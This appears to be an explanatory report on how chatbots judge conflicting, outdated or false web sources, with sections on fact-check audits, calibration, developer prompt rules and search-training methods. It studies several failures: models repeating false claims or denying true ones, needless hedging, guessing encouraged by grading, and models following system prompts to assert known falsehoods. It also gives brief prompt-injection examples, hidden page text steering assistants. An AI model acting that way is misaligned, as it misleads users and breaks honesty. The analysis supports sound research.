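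| Relation between the pages | Questions | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer plainly |
| Answers that are compatible | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Some pages outdated | 62 | Give the newest information |
| Some pages false | 5 | Ignore the false pages |

The annotators found false information for only five questions, and at least one of these cases looks like an honest mistake. For a question about when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one page gave May 30, 2017, the date of the last episode. The first had aired on April 4.

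Many apparent contradictions disappeared when the researchers read the full pages. Search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the articles were about different events in the company's history. A model should check whether two pages answer the same question before deciding one is false.

Without help, the models gave the recommended kind of response 59 to 68% of the time. Telling them how the pages were related raised the rate by 24 percentage points on average, mostly because they got better at describing debates. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning improved from 36% to 88% on conflicting opinions, but only from 74% to 80% on outdated and false pages. On questions with one current answer, a frequent fault was needless hedging. One response treated an old count of visitors to the International Space Station and a different figure as a disagreement between sources,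 when the number had grown.

The share of false pages depends heavily on the question. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods alone make up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity checks. Suppose a model distrusts 90% of false pages and 5% of true ones. If 1% of the pages it reads are false, as might be the case for a question about Toyota, only 15% of the pages it distrusts will be false. If 25% are false, as might be the case for a question about a viral video, the figure is 86%.

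### Chatbots and false claims in circulation

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims it was checking. Its reporters put a neutrally worded question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article, then asked again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some errors involved several chatbots.

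Most of the claims concerned images or videos, and many presented real but old events as new. ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook footage of a September 2025 march in London for footage of a march in May 2026. Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. In one case, web text misled a Gemini model, which falsely stated that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as support.

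Fact checks often helped. After the charity published its article about a fake picture of a Ryanair aircraft window, every model that had called the picture real corrected itself. But Gemini 3.1 Pro kept saying that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. Grok withdrew a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then denied that Mamdani was the mayor of New York. In four of the 39 errors, a model denied something true.

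The charity did not say how many questions it asked, so its results don't give an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that it had used developer access instead of the ordinary apps, and Google added that the models tested were out of date. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that Gemini consistently debunked them, but fact checks were already online by then, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered when the claims were new.

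Chatbots did better on established subjects. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes ten weeks of daily tests with 22 questions, including some on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. No chatbot repeated the main falsehoods on the more sensitive topics, but some presented outdated rules or figures as current.

According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots asked about false news claims repeated them in 35% of answers in August 2025, nearly double the rate a year before. Over the same period, as chatbots began to search the web, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If chatbots debunked the claim whenever they answered without repeating it, correct debunking also rose, from about half of responses to 65%. NewsGuard blames part of the increase in errors on sites that disinformation networks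 had seeded with falsehoods and that chatbots treated as credible.

By January 2026 the rate had changed only modestly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. All ten claims in the audit were false, so it did not measure how often chatbots reject true ones.

A wider test suggests that chatbots often make mistakes about current affairs even when the questions aren't chosen to target known falsehoods. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the startup Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news and found factual errors in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors came from relying on a false page, since a model can also misread a true one.

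### Checking a page by searching further

Unlike the models in TREKBench-Ctrl, a chatbot with search can investigate a doubtful page. It has four main cues, and each can mislead it.

A model can judge a report partly by who published it. If a page appears to come from a news agency, the model can look for the same report on the agency's own site. If it does not recognise the publisher, it can search for what others have written about it. A little-known source is sometimes better than a famous one. For example, a school's own staff page is better evidence about its head teacher than a national newspaper. Judging by the publisher fails when someone imitates a trusted one, or when a site has changed hands since the model learned about it. A reliable publisher can also be wrong, especially in the first hours of a story.

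**The model should check whether anyone else confirms the claim.** It should look for the original source, such as a court record or a company announcement, since copied reports add little evidence. As in the PayPal case, the search query should leave out the disputed answer, so "most Album of the Year wins" is better than "John Hanes six Grammys". A true report of a very recent event may have no confirmation yet, and a report of a small local event may never get any. For a breaking story, searching again a few hours later can be more useful than reading more copies now.

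**Dates inside the text.** The date at the top of a page is easy to change, but the text often mentions past events, people in office or figures that show when it was written. A page dated 2026 that describes a 2024 ceremony as next month's is probably old. Searching for a distinctive sentence may turn up the original with its real date. Dating a page by its text catches republished pages but not fabricated ones, where everything except the false answer may be accurate and current. The best check for those is to find the page they were copied from. An old passage also doesn't prove deception, because honest publishers often update only part of an article.

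**Fit with well-established knowledge.** Some figures, such as the number of people who have visited the space station or the best score on a test, can only rise. One source gave 258 visitors by May 2022 and another gave 279 by March 2024, so a page that gives 244 for 2026 must be wrong or using an older count. A model that remembers no earlier values can search for them. But a modest falsehood may fit as well as the truth. General knowledge can't show whether a budget is $9.5 billion or $11 billion, and a true report of a breakthrough may fit worse than a cautious false one. Checking fit is most useful against claims that conflict with arithmetic, physical limits or facts that rarely change, and least useful for judging surprising news.

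### Believing a page and obeying it

Deciding whether a page is true is separate from deciding whether to follow instructions on it. A model can accept a newspaper's report of an election result and still ignore an instruction on the same page to email the result to someone, because accurate reporting doesn't give the newspaper authority over the user's email.

A model can also refuse a page's instructions without rejecting all its facts. If a shop owner hides text on the shop's page telling AI assistants to recommend it, the opening hours are probably still right. The positive customer reviews deserve less trust, since the owner has already tried to manipulate the reader.

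Ahdritz and Kleiman argue that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page, succeeds because models are poor at ignoring parts of their context, and that the same weakness leads models to include a fan-fiction story in a factual summary. They suggest that training models to be better at ignoring unwanted text might also help with untrustworthy sources, but they did not test this.

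A model that never follows instructions in a retrieved page can still do harm by acting on a false claim in one. Suppose a user asks it to donate to a charity, and a page falsely reports that the charity has a new bank account. The model could send the money to a thief while following only the user's instructions. Before paying, it should confirm the account on the charity's own site, which it should find without using any link on the page.

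## What should a model say about a claim it cannot verify?

If a model can't confirm that a charity has a new bank account, it should hold back the donation, but it still has to respond to the user. It may also have to respond without confirming a claim when its search tool is off or a search finds only one doubtful page. Its answer should tell the user how much to rely on the claim. Developers have published rules for such answers, but the rules work better in some situations than in others.

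### Belief and speech

The confidence of a model's reply can differ from its belief in a claim, meaning only how strongly its memory and reasoning favour that claim. Researchers can estimate belief from token probabilities, as Wu and colleagues did, or by asking a question many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. The confidence of a reply depends on its wording. In jefftk's example, Gemini usually answered as if its search results were real, even after reasoning that they were simulated.

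Instructions can change what a model says without changing what it believes. Anthropic found that, in some circumstances, Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts to assert claims it knew were false. Teaching the model more facts wouldn't fix this. Telling a model to sound cautious also doesn't make it better at recognising false claims.

### Calibration and the Brier score

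A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. Of the claims that it calls 80% likely, about 80% should be true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also reflects how well the model separates true claims from false ones:

**Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. A claim to which the model assigns a probability of 80% contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false.

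Suppose a model retrieves 100 claims, of which 80 are true. The table shows the scores for five ways of stating confidence.

| What the model says | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for every claim | No | 0.20 |
| 80% for every claim | Yes | 0.16 |
| 95% for 80 claims (76 true) and 20% for 20 claims (4 true) | Yes | 0.07 |
| 95% for 80 claims and 20% for 20 claims, chosen at random | No | 0.25 |
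| 50% for every claim | No | 0.25 |

The model that says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help a user decide which claims to check. A user with time to check 20 claims would have to pick them at random and would find about 4 of the 20 false ones. If the model hedged selectively, as in the third row, the user could check the 20 doubtful claims and find 16 of the false ones.

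For a calibrated model, the gain over uniform hedging is the average squared distance between each group's share of true claims and the overall share. Here it is 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8)² = 0.09, which lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.07. Forecasters call this quantity resolution. The model in the fourth row has zero resolution because it hedges true and false claims at the same rate, and it scores worse than if it had hedged every claim equally.

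A model also gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to a claim. Lower scores are better, and if the model assigns 70%, its expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Assistants mostly express doubt in words, but the same test applies. If the claims a model introduces with "probably" are true as often as those it states flatly, the word is useless to the reader.

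### Search can raise confidence faster than accuracy

*BrowseComp* (2025), by Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI, tests models on questions whose answers are hard to find on the web and measures the models' stated confidence. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without browsing and 1.9% with it. With browsing, its stated confidence rose much more than its accuracy, so its calibration error, the gap between the two, rose from 69% to 82%.

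The size of these gaps is weak evidence about ordinary questions or newer models, since the researchers chose questions that models failed and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The increase is more informative, because the questions were the same both times. NewsGuard's audits showed a similar pattern, in which chatbots stopped declining questions about false news claims as they began to search. Finding a page on a subject seems to make a model more willing to answer, even if the page is poor evidence.

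Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will tend to end up with models that are good at guessing.

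The researchers propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so the expected score for answering with confidence p is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. This is positive only when p is above 75%.

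A comparison OpenAI published with the paper shows how much the grading matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 on 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

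A model can also be too ready to decline. Pęzik and colleagues' refusal rates of up to 99% were appropriate for questions about events after the cutoff, but a model that refused as often about older events would be useless. (Whether such scores work as training rewards is a separate question.)

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic gives other models the same rules as Claude Opus 5 about events after their training cutoff. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page with the September prompt in English, asks the model to answer as an informed person from its cutoff month, June 2026, would. It also asks the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify without search. When a user asks about current officeholders, for example, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest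 a web search. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains the same rules, with a January cutoff.

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic included a notice in the Opus 5 prompt about the suspension of two other models to prevent incorrect answers. Anthropic added that the situation may have changed since the notice, so the model should look for newer information if it can search. The November prompt for Opus 4.7 contains no such notice. If a user asked both models about the suspension and neither could search, Opus 5 should confirm it and Opus 4.7 should neither confirm nor deny it. Both answers would be right because the models have different evidence. But a developer can supply facts this way only for the few events it expects users to ask about.

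Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 another rule about details such as web addresses, names and figures. The model should say when it can't verify a detail it states, and if it has no real basis for the detail, it should say that it doesn't know. The advice against baseless guesses is sound. But a model without search can verify very little of what it recalls, so if it followed the rest of the rule literally, it would attach a warning even to the date of the French Revolution. This is the uniform hedging in the second row of the table. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 asks for a warning when the model isn't certain that what it recalls is true and relevant. This is a better test, because a model can be certain of some memories and unsure of others.

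OpenAI (2025) gives a more general rule of thumb in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The more uncertain the model is, and the more harm a wrong answer could do, the more explicit it should be about its uncertainty. OpenAI prefers everyday phrases such as "I think" to percentages, unless the user asks for numbers. It also prefers round figures to exact ones when the model is unsure of a quantity.

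One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard this is to apply. OpenAI says a model asked for Paraguay's population should search and reply that it is approximately 6,972,807 as of January 2025, citing Worldometer and United Nations data. It marks the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as wrong because it is probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, far more than a population would normally grow in two or three years. The figures probably differ because of how they were produced, so the newer one isn't necessarily closer to the truth. "Approximately 6,972,807" also implies more precision than anyone has. A better answer would be "between 6 and 7 million", with both sources and a sentence on why they differ.

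The Spec also gives no authority by default to text from tools, including web pages, so the model should treat any instructions in that text as information.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Spec, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it.

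Google relies more on the developers who build products with its models. Its guidance for Gemini 3 tells developers to state the current year and the model's cutoff in their instructions. This is sensible, though jefftk's prompt gave the date and Gemini still took the search results for a simulation. Google Cloud also suggests having the model check that it has the information or ability it needs before it answers. A model asked to summarise the day's headlines from the *New York Times*, for example, should first check whether it can open the paper's home page, and if it can't, reply "No Info" and stop. This prevents it from inventing headlines. For other questions, though, "No Info" would leave out anything useful the model did know.

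### Three tests of "neither confirm nor deny"

Suppose a user tells Fable 5.1, with search off, that somebody has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The model should start by neither confirming nor denying the claim. A flat denial would repeat ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro's capture, and a confirmation would rest only on the user's word. Models often have to answer without searching even in products that can search because, as CJR explains, searching is slow and expensive, and automated systems decide which questions need it.

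A model that follows the rule but stops there is being evasive. Suppose users say that, since the cutoff, a central bank has changed its interest rate, a company has replaced its chief executive, and Poland has moved its capital to London. The model can't check any of these claims, but it has learned roughly how often such facts change. If it gives the same noncommittal reply to all three, it doesn't use this knowledge. An informed person from June 2026 would call the rate change quite likely and the new capital almost certainly a mistake, so Anthropic's comparison supports the fuller answer.

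"I can neither confirm nor deny that" sounds as if the model is withholding information. If asked about a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the model could reply: "I can't check this without a web search. As far as I know, it was unproved in June 2026, but someone may have proved it since."

If a model has search and finds PayPal's announcement of its new chief executive and Fortune's report on it, Anthropic's rule no longer applies, because it covers only claims that the model can't verify without search. The model should answer that Enrique Lores has run PayPal since March 1, 2026, without a caveat. Adding that this happened after its cutoff and may not be accurate would cast doubt on a well-supported fact for a reason unrelated to the evidence. The cutoff explains why the model didn't already know the answer, which the user doesn't need to hear.

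A model might carry the habit over from conversations without search, so developers need separate rules for using search results. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1 about its prompt, it listed guidelines on web search and citation among the parts Anthropic had not published. The model was describing its own instructions, so some details could be wrong.

A search may also find only a single report from a careless outlet. In the earlier illustration, such a report raised the chance that a company had a new chief executive from 10% to 68%. If the same outlet reported that the chief executive was in prison, the chance of that might rise from 0.1% to only about 2%.

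A model could truthfully say "I can neither confirm nor deny this" about both reports, but that wouldn't help the user. For the new chief executive, the model should say that one outlet has reported the change, that the report is fairly plausible, and that it found no announcement from the company. For the prison story, it should say that it found only one unreliable report and that the claim is probably false.

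### Naming the source

Attribution is a common middle course between asserting a claim and withholding it, as in "the *Northfield Gazette* reported on December 3 that Anna Reyes will resign". OpenAI recommends something close to this when a user asks why one company, Acme, wants to buy another, XYZ. The model should mention reports that Acme is interested, offer possible reasons, and point out that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that treats the plan as fact. It also rejects one that calls everything speculation, because the user would learn nothing from it.

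The question about Acme itself contains an unverified claim, that Acme wants to buy XYZ at all. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test of such questions. Researchers inserted one wrong detail into a question about recent news and added "insufficient information to answer" to the possible replies. Outside a multiple-choice test, that reply is right only if the search doesn't settle whether the claim is true. If the model finds that the question names the wrong person, it should correct the name and answer the question the user meant to ask.

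Attribution shows the reader where a claim came from and how old it is. An attributed sentence also stays true if the situation changes after the report. The *Gazette* did report the resignation on December 3, even if Reyes changed her mind on December 4.

The disadvantage is that the sentence is just as true if the *Gazette* made the story up. A model could attribute every claim it repeated, never make a false statement, and leave all the judgement to the reader. A parent at the school may know that the *Gazette* is always right about staff changes, but a reader in another country has probably never heard of it, and may have asked the model precisely to avoid investigating local newspapers. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises users to review the sources that Claude cites. This is a reasonable safeguard for an important decision, but a user who has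 to do it for every sentence gains little over using a search engine.

A model should usually give its own assessment along with the source. An answer such as "The only report I found is on an anonymous blog, and the school's website still lists Reyes, so I doubt it" lets the reader accept the judgement or check the evidence on the two pages. When the evidence is strong, the model should state the fact first and can cite the source with a link. If there were strong evidence of a proof, "According to the Lean community, the Riemann hypothesis has been proved" would sound too doubtful.

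An attribution is also a factual claim and can be wrong. In Walters and colleagues' study, when models cited a page for an outdated answer, the page usually contradicted the answer. A model should open a page before citing it, and make clear whether a date is when the event happened or when the page was published. It should not write "several outlets report" if the outlets all copied one news agency, because readers will reasonably assume that several newsrooms checked the story.

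Naming the source does little to protect someone from a false accusation. "A blog claims that head teacher Anna Reyes stole school funds" may be an accurate account of the blog, but many people will remember only the theft. OpenAI's list of risks from its models includes damaging errors about a person, which can spread through social media. OpenAI also tells its models to omit uncertain details that the answer doesn't need. The model should therefore leave the accusation out if a user asks only who the head teacher is. If the user asks about the accusation, the model can reply that it found no reliable report supporting it.

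### How the stakes change the answer

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When an answer might be wrong, the choice between answering confidently, hedging and not answering also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. The values below are illustrative.

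| Result | Value for a trivia question | Value for a question about a drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 4 | 4 |
| Hedged right answer | 3 | 3 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −2 | −12 |
| Confident wrong answer | −6 | −31 |

For the trivia question, if a model is right with probability p, the expected value of a hedged answer is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2, which is better than no answer when p is above 40%. The expected value of a confident answer is 10p − 6, which is better still when p is above 80%. For the drug dose, the same calculation gives thresholds of 80% and 95%. A model that is 68% sure should therefore hedge on the trivia question and give no figure for the dose.

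Anthropic is stricter about doses of over-the-counter medicine for children. When a user asks about one, Opus 5 should find the product's label and check it against an official copy, such as one on the US government site DailyMed. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should not give a number from memory, even if its confidence is high. It should refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. This is a small inconvenience for the user, because the label is normally on the bottle.

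When the stakes are high, a model should sometimes mention a claim even if it is probably false. Suppose a search finds one unconfirmed report that a manufacturer has recalled a child's car seat, and the model gives it a 30% chance of being true. Keeping quiet could leave a child in an unsafe seat, while a false report would take the parent a few minutes to check on the manufacturer's website. The model should mention the report, explain that it is unconfirmed, and tell the parent where to check.

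Even accurate caveats make answers longer, and users who see a warning on every reply will probably stop reading the warnings. Anthropic tells its models to keep disclaimers brief. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant had reduced unnecessary caveats, along with "overly declarative phrasing". But a developer that measures only how often users complain about caveats could remove useful ones too, so it should also check how often the model's unhedged statements are wrong.

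### When the developer allows only supplied documents

Some developers tell a model to answer only from documents they supply. For example, a company might want its support assistant to quote the current returns policy, not an older one from the model's training data. Google Cloud warns that without a clear instruction, Gemini may fall back on its training when the supplied text contradicts well-known facts, such as when a prompt describes crabs as fictional. Google Cloud recommends telling the model explicitly that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session.

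Google Cloud's sample instruction is stricter than necessary. It has the model treat any fact missing from the documents as "completely untruthful" and "completely unsupported", but an unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a school may offer parental leave even if its staff handbook doesn't mention it. A model that took the instruction literally could tell a teacher that the school has no parental leave. The sample's final sentence is safer because it has the model reply that the information is not available.

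The sample also forbids the model to infer anything from the supplied facts. On the same page, Google Cloud warns that a broad ban on inference can make a model fail at simple arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. Its better wording tells the model to calculate and reason from the text, but not to use outside information.

Jeripity Venkata found that models mostly obey such instructions, so the accuracy of their answers depends on the documents, which may be old or wrong.

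When a model cannot verify a claim, attributing it to its source works particularly well. Suppose a school's assistant has only a 2024 handbook, which lists Tom Hale as head teacher. The handbook can't establish that he still holds the post, but the assistant can say, "The 2024 handbook lists Tom Hale as head teacher." That answer follows the developer's instruction and remains true after someone else takes over. It also lets the user see why the information might be out of date.

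The case is harder when a developer restricts a pharmacy's AI assistant to a leaflet from 2022, but the model learned in training that regulators have since lowered the maximum dose. The developer may have good reasons for the restriction, since the model's memory could be wrong and the pharmacy is responsible for its leaflets. But a patient who takes too much could be seriously harmed. The model can still protect the patient, without quoting a dose from memory, by giving the leaflet's date, warning that the advice may have changed, and telling the patient to ask a pharmacist before taking the drug.

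If the developer also ordered the model to describe the 2022 dose as current, the model should refuse, because it would be stating something it has good reason to think is false. Restricting the model's sources only limits what it can tell the user.

Sometimes another program reads the model's answer, and it may accept only a name or a number. OpenAI wants its models to follow the required format, which can leave no room for a caveat. The developer should then add fields to the format for the source, its date and whether the model could confirm the claim. Otherwise the program will receive only "Tom Hale", whether the name came from this morning's staff list or a two-year-old handbook.

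## How can a model be trained to weigh new claims well?

A developer can require a source and a date in every answer, but the model still has to judge which claims to believe, and that judgement comes mostly from training. Researchers have tried to improve it by adding dates to the training text, by fine-tuning on chosen examples, and by rewarding models for how they use a search tool. Most of these researchers tested small models on facts from before the training cutoff, so their results are only indirect evidence of how models handle news.

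### Dates on the training text

Ordinary pre-training mixes text from many years without marking when each piece was written. A model may read that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers, with nothing to show which came later. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried adding the year. They trained Google's T5 further on news articles from 2010 to 2018, teaching it to fill in hidden names and dates. They trained one version with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each sentence and another on the same articles without the prefix.

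The researchers then asked about facts that change, such as who held a job or which team an athlete played for. On questions about 2019 and 2020, the version with dates had an F1 score of 22.2, compared with 19.8 for the version without them. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither version could name people who had taken over after 2018. The version with dates did better because it more often kept answers that were still right.

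On 86 hand-written questions about future years, the model also lost confidence fastest about things that change often, such as the city that hosts the NBA All-Star Game. Its confidence about landmarks such as the Space Needle stayed almost flat for the first few years. The model had apparently learned rough rates of change from dated text alone. It also needed only 10,000 more training steps, half of them on 2019 news, to match a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

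In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could make a model prefer the newest facts it already knew. They collected 20,148 questions with at least five different answers each between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the correct answers for 2019 best. After fine-tuning on the 2022 answers to 5,000 other questions, its F1 score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Putting the year and a few examples in the prompt instead raised the score to 27.4, so the main advantage of fine-tuning was that it worked when the question mentioned no date.

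In another version, the researchers trained Llama 2 to begin by stating the year its knowledge of the answer came from. This version scored slightly lower for 2022, at 25.7, but when an answer is dated 2019, the reader can see that it may need checking.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less current. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, an older set of search queries, its answers shifted towards those that were correct in 2017. Developers who reuse old question sets in post-training may be causing the same shift without noticing.

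*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design that trains a separate network on each two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question comes with a date, the system switches off every network whose slice ends after that date and combines the others. This reduced errors from using later knowledge by up to 15%. The design can't help with events after the last slice.

In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a small model facts that change by adding parameters and giving it the current time as an input. They asked 62 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair before an update and one after. The model got none of the pairs right. When it could instead retrieve four dated records, it got all 62 right. For facts that change, it therefore seems better to keep dated documents and train the model to read them well.

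### Reasoning from an earlier date

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, trained models to answer as if the date were earlier, using only what people knew then. A model describing Twitter as of May 2015, for example, should mention the 140-character limit but not Elon Musk's purchase of the company. Answering this way is useful for tasks such as testing an investment strategy on past data.

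Even strong models are bad at answering as of an earlier date. On questions about events after the stated date, GPT-5.4 gave the real outcome 22% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and either instruction worked better before the question than after it. A model that reliably kept track of the date would respond the same way to all of these prompts. These results fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on text with shifted years changed the year a model stated but usually not its tenses.

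Ding and colleagues' method, temporal critique fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Take a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write a critique that identifies anything in the answer that people learned only after the date, and a verdict on whether the answer is acceptable.
3. Fine-tune a smaller model to write the same critique and verdict.
4. In use, give that model a question and a date, and let it answer directly without writing a critique.

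The table shows how often the models used later knowledge, as a share of questions for the short questions and as a share of claims for the encyclopedia-style articles.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, questions | Qwen2.5-7B, articles | Qwen2.5-14B, questions | Qwen2.5-14B, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 21.8% | 69.8% | 23.3% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
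| Fine-tuning on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 11.8% |

The paper's main figure for the 7B model, a reduction of 41.89 percentage points, is the average of a 76-point fall on questions and a fall of about 8 points on articles. The result on questions also overstates the method's success, because a model that declined to answer or guessed wrongly would not count as using later knowledge. But the critiques did teach the model something specific about dates. When the researchers replaced them with critiques of general accuracy, the 7B model's rate of using later knowledge on articles went back up to 22%.

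So training can make a stated date control which facts a model uses, if the model practises comparing facts with dates. A developer could try the same method for dates after the model's training cutoff. For an answer written two years after the cutoff, the critique would flag "Tom Hale is the head teacher" as possibly out of date. It would also flag any claim that a news report is fictional because of its date. Ding and colleagues did not test this, and it may be harder because the model has to allow for facts it has never seen, rather than withhold facts it knows.

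Their training could do harm if a developer used it alone, because all of its examples treat information from after the stated date as unacceptable. A model that applied this lesson in ordinary conversations and was wrong about the date might reject real news. Adding examples in which the stated date is current and the news is acceptable should reduce that risk.

### Fine-tuning on agreement and contradiction

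Two methods from 2023 address conflicts between a document and what a model learned in training, but neither shows the user which source is right. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) trains the model to give priority to the document. DisentQA trains it to give one answer from the document and one from memory, and the user chooses between them.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, instead give the model three numbers to help it choose between a document and its own memory. The numbers estimate how closely the document matches the question's subject, whether the facts are consistent, and how well the model could answer from memory. The system learns to make the first two estimates from Wikidata facts, each paired with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. A short learned prefix then passes all three numbers to the model, whose own parameters stay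 the same.

On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B used a document to fill a gap in its knowledge 42% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 44% with KAFT and 69% with the new method. The evidence on false documents is much less clear. According to the paper's abstract, misleading documents overrode correct knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often with the method. In its table of results, however, the corresponding figure for Llama 3 8B rises from 19.5% to 61.9%, although it is labelled as a measure where lower is better. The label is probably reversed, since the table marks the highest figures as the best, but in that case the paper gives no reliable figure for how well the method resists false documents.

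Ye and colleagues also propose a simple rule: trust memory when the model's score for answering from memory is above 0.7. Their models already behaved much like this, replacing the remembered answer only 4% of the time when the score was above 0.7 but about 42% of the time when it was below 0.3. The rule is bad for news because a model can have high confidence in a fact that has since changed, which is also a problem with Wu and colleagues' confidence scores. Ye and colleagues report no results on facts that changed after the cutoff.

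### Rewards for searching

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied reinforcement learning to search:

1. The model works on a question, alternating between reasoning and searching until it gives a final answer.
2. A program awards 1 point if the answer exactly matches the right one, and 0 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It ignores the words of the retrieved passages, so the model learns from its own choices instead of learning to reproduce the pages.

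On seven question sets, this method achieved average relative gains of 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 20% for Qwen2.5-3B over other ways of using retrieval.

But this reward gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know, a flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in most tests. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured the effect in *EchoSpec* by removing the evidence for some questions from the search collection. Qwen2.5-7B originally declined to answer 47% of these questions, but only 3 to 14% after 100 steps of Search-R1's training.

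The training also taught models little about copied claims. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased pages that all made the same false claim, while leaving the page with the real evidence in place. Across twelve models, 58 to 73% of the previously correct answers changed to the false one. Search-R1 was four to five points worse than the model it started from. The main problem was that the copies filled the top search results and the models stopped looking. Three models studied more closely repeated the false claim 70 to 85% of the time when they had not found the real evidence, and 25 to 34% of the time when they had.

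EchoSpec is their training method for this problem. It changes the search collection in five ways, each with a known right response.

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add copies of the page with the evidence | The original answer |
| Add pages that repeat the true answer | The original answer |
| Add pages that repeat a false answer | The original answer |
| Edit the evidence to give a new answer | The new answer |
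| Remove the evidence | Decline to answer |

The pages that repeat true answers and those that repeat false ones differ only in the answer, so a model can't tell them apart by their style or number and has to find the original evidence. The edited page is the closest of the five to a superseded fact, because the model has to accept a new answer from a good source.

The model first imitates successful searches, then learns from rewards. In simplified form, it gets 1 point for a right answer with the evidence, 0 for declining to answer a question that has an answer, and −λ for a wrong answer. Like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, this sets a confidence threshold. Answering scores better on average than declining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which puts the threshold at only about 9%. A developer who wanted a more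 careful model would set λ much higher.

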